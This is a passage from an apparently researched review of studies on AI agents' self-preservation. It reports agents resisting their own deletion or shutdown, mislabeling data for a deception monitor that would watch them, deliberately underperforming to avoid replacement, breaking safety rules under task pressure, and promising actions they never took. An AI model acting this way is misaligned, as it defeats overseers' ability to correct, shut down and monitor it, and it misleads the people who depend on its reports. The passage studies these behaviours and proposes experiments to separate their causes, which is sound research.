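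An agent's stated reason may differ from its motive. Part of the drop from 10% to 3% is unsurprising, because an agent has less reason to mention deletion when nobody plans to delete it. The drop in blocked outcomes is stronger evidence, because the researchers checked the agents' recorded actions. Stated reasons can also be incomplete. In 35 episodes, gpt-oss-120b resisted and reasoned privately mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17.

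The version in which others can cover the work is a better test of the goal-based argument. If agents resist only because their work would suffer, they should mostly stop resisting once that work is safe. But blocked outcomes fell by only about a third, and agents cited their own fate as often as before. The argument could still hold if an agent's goal includes future work that nobody else has promised to do. Under the same argument, a better successor should also have reduced resistance, but the drop of 5 percentage points could have been chance.

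The researchers also compared pairs of scenarios with the same decision but different consequences. In one pair, agents labeled examples for training a monitor that would detect deception. They mislabeled deceptive examples in 21% of episodes if the monitor would watch them, compared with 7% if it would watch another agent or a human employee. In another pair, agents deliberately did badly on a test in 24% of episodes if a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% if the score had no such consequence.

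Other pairs showed resistance that did not protect the agent. A coding agent resisted deleting itself and its memory in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. When agents had to apply a cost-cutting rule, they protected an ordinary tool in 64% of episodes and themselves in 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. No agent in this pair cited its own fate.

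Some of the apparent resistance may also be a failure to complete the task. In 35% of the episodes with self-preservation, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did. The simulated person stayed silent after handing over the decision, but a real person might have reminded the agent.

### Conflicting results on deletion threats

Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether a threat of deletion changes an agent's behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Mia Hopman and others in which such a threat made Gemini 3 Pro more likely to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. With one version of the prompt, removing the threat nearly eliminated scheming.

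Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found no such effect. They gave ten models seven realistic tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The table shows the effect of several changes, with 210 runs for each version.

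| Version | Compared with | Change in use of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the agent's existence | same task with critical stakes | −0.5 points |
| Critical stakes | ordinary task | 0.0 points |
| Vague rules | ordinary task | +4.8 points |
| Shortcut permitted | ordinary task | +6.2 points |
| Official procedure blocked | ordinary task | +15.7 points |

Threatening the agent's existence lowered the number of shortcuts from four to three, while blocking the official procedure raised it from four to 37. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it less often if it didn't help with the task. These results suggest that the agents were mainly trying to finish their work.

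The test could have missed a modest effect of the threat. If a threat doubled the use of shortcuts from 2% to 4%, researchers would need about 580 runs per version for the difference to reach two standard errors. In most tasks, the shortcut also didn't obviously help the agent survive. Taking another team's cloud credits, for example, might save the service but not the agent. In SurvAIval, by contrast, the agent's own decision determined whether it would be deleted or restricted, so resisting could protect it.

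The choice of models also explains some of the disagreement. Replacing deletion with restriction lowered blocked outcomes by 39 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, but hardly changed them for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not test Claude Haiku 5.5, and two-thirds of the shortcuts they recorded came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and another Gemini model. In both studies, then, the threat made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the studies' averages differed.

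Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested shutdown more directly by telling models, partway through a series of math problems, that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to comply, but in only 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. This large drop suggests that unclear priorities caused much of the models' interference. But Grok 4 still resisted about 90% of the time after the researchers told it that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else.

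*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Schlatter and colleagues' results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. Zhang and colleagues report that telling models they would never run again raised resistance modestly, and only in models that already resisted.

Pressure can also come from the task alone. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studied agents that could not reach their goals without breaking safety rules. The agents tended to sacrifice safety for the goal, and those with more advanced reasoning did so faster because they constructed justifications. This matches the effect of blocking the official procedure in *Instrumental Choices*. If a test both threatens an agent and makes its task impossible, either pressure could cause any misconduct that follows.

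### Threat, task or role

An experiment could separate the effects of the threat and the task by changing one while holding the other fixed. For example, an agent could have to decide whether to approve the removal of a program that is leaking clients' data. The program could be the agent itself or an unrelated tool, with or without a reliable substitute available to do its work.

| | Substitute available | No substitute |
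|---|---|---|
| Agent will be deleted | threat only | threat and harm to the task |
| Tool will be deleted | neither | harm to the task only |

If agents resisted their own deletion more than another program's, even when a substitute could do the work, that would suggest that a threat to the agent itself matters. If they resisted only when there was no substitute, regardless of which program was going to be deleted, the task would be enough to explain their resistance. SurvAIval tests parts of this design in separate scenarios but doesn't combine them all in one decision.

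This experiment would not rule out role-playing, because a model playing a threatened machine would also resist more when its own deletion was at stake. Researchers could separate the consequence from the wording by testing two versions. In the first, the agent could learn that it would be permanently deleted only by inferring it from a routine maintenance schedule. In the second, the prompt would describe an ordinary restart that erased nothing as death. An agent that responds to the consequence should resist only in the first version, while one that responds to a familiar story should resist only in the second.

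The evidence on whether these agents are role-playing is mixed. In SurvAIval, agents blocked fewer outcomes when the prompt exaggerated the consequences, so dramatic language doesn't seem to have caused their resistance. But Qwen3.8-27B kept returning to its assigned goal in its private reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues think it looked more like playing a role than protecting itself. Kimi K3 wrote in 95% of its recorded episodes that it was probably in a test, and it still showed self-preservation in 29%. This makes it less likely that the model resisted only because it believed the threat was real, but a model can recognize a test and still play the part it thinks the test calls for.
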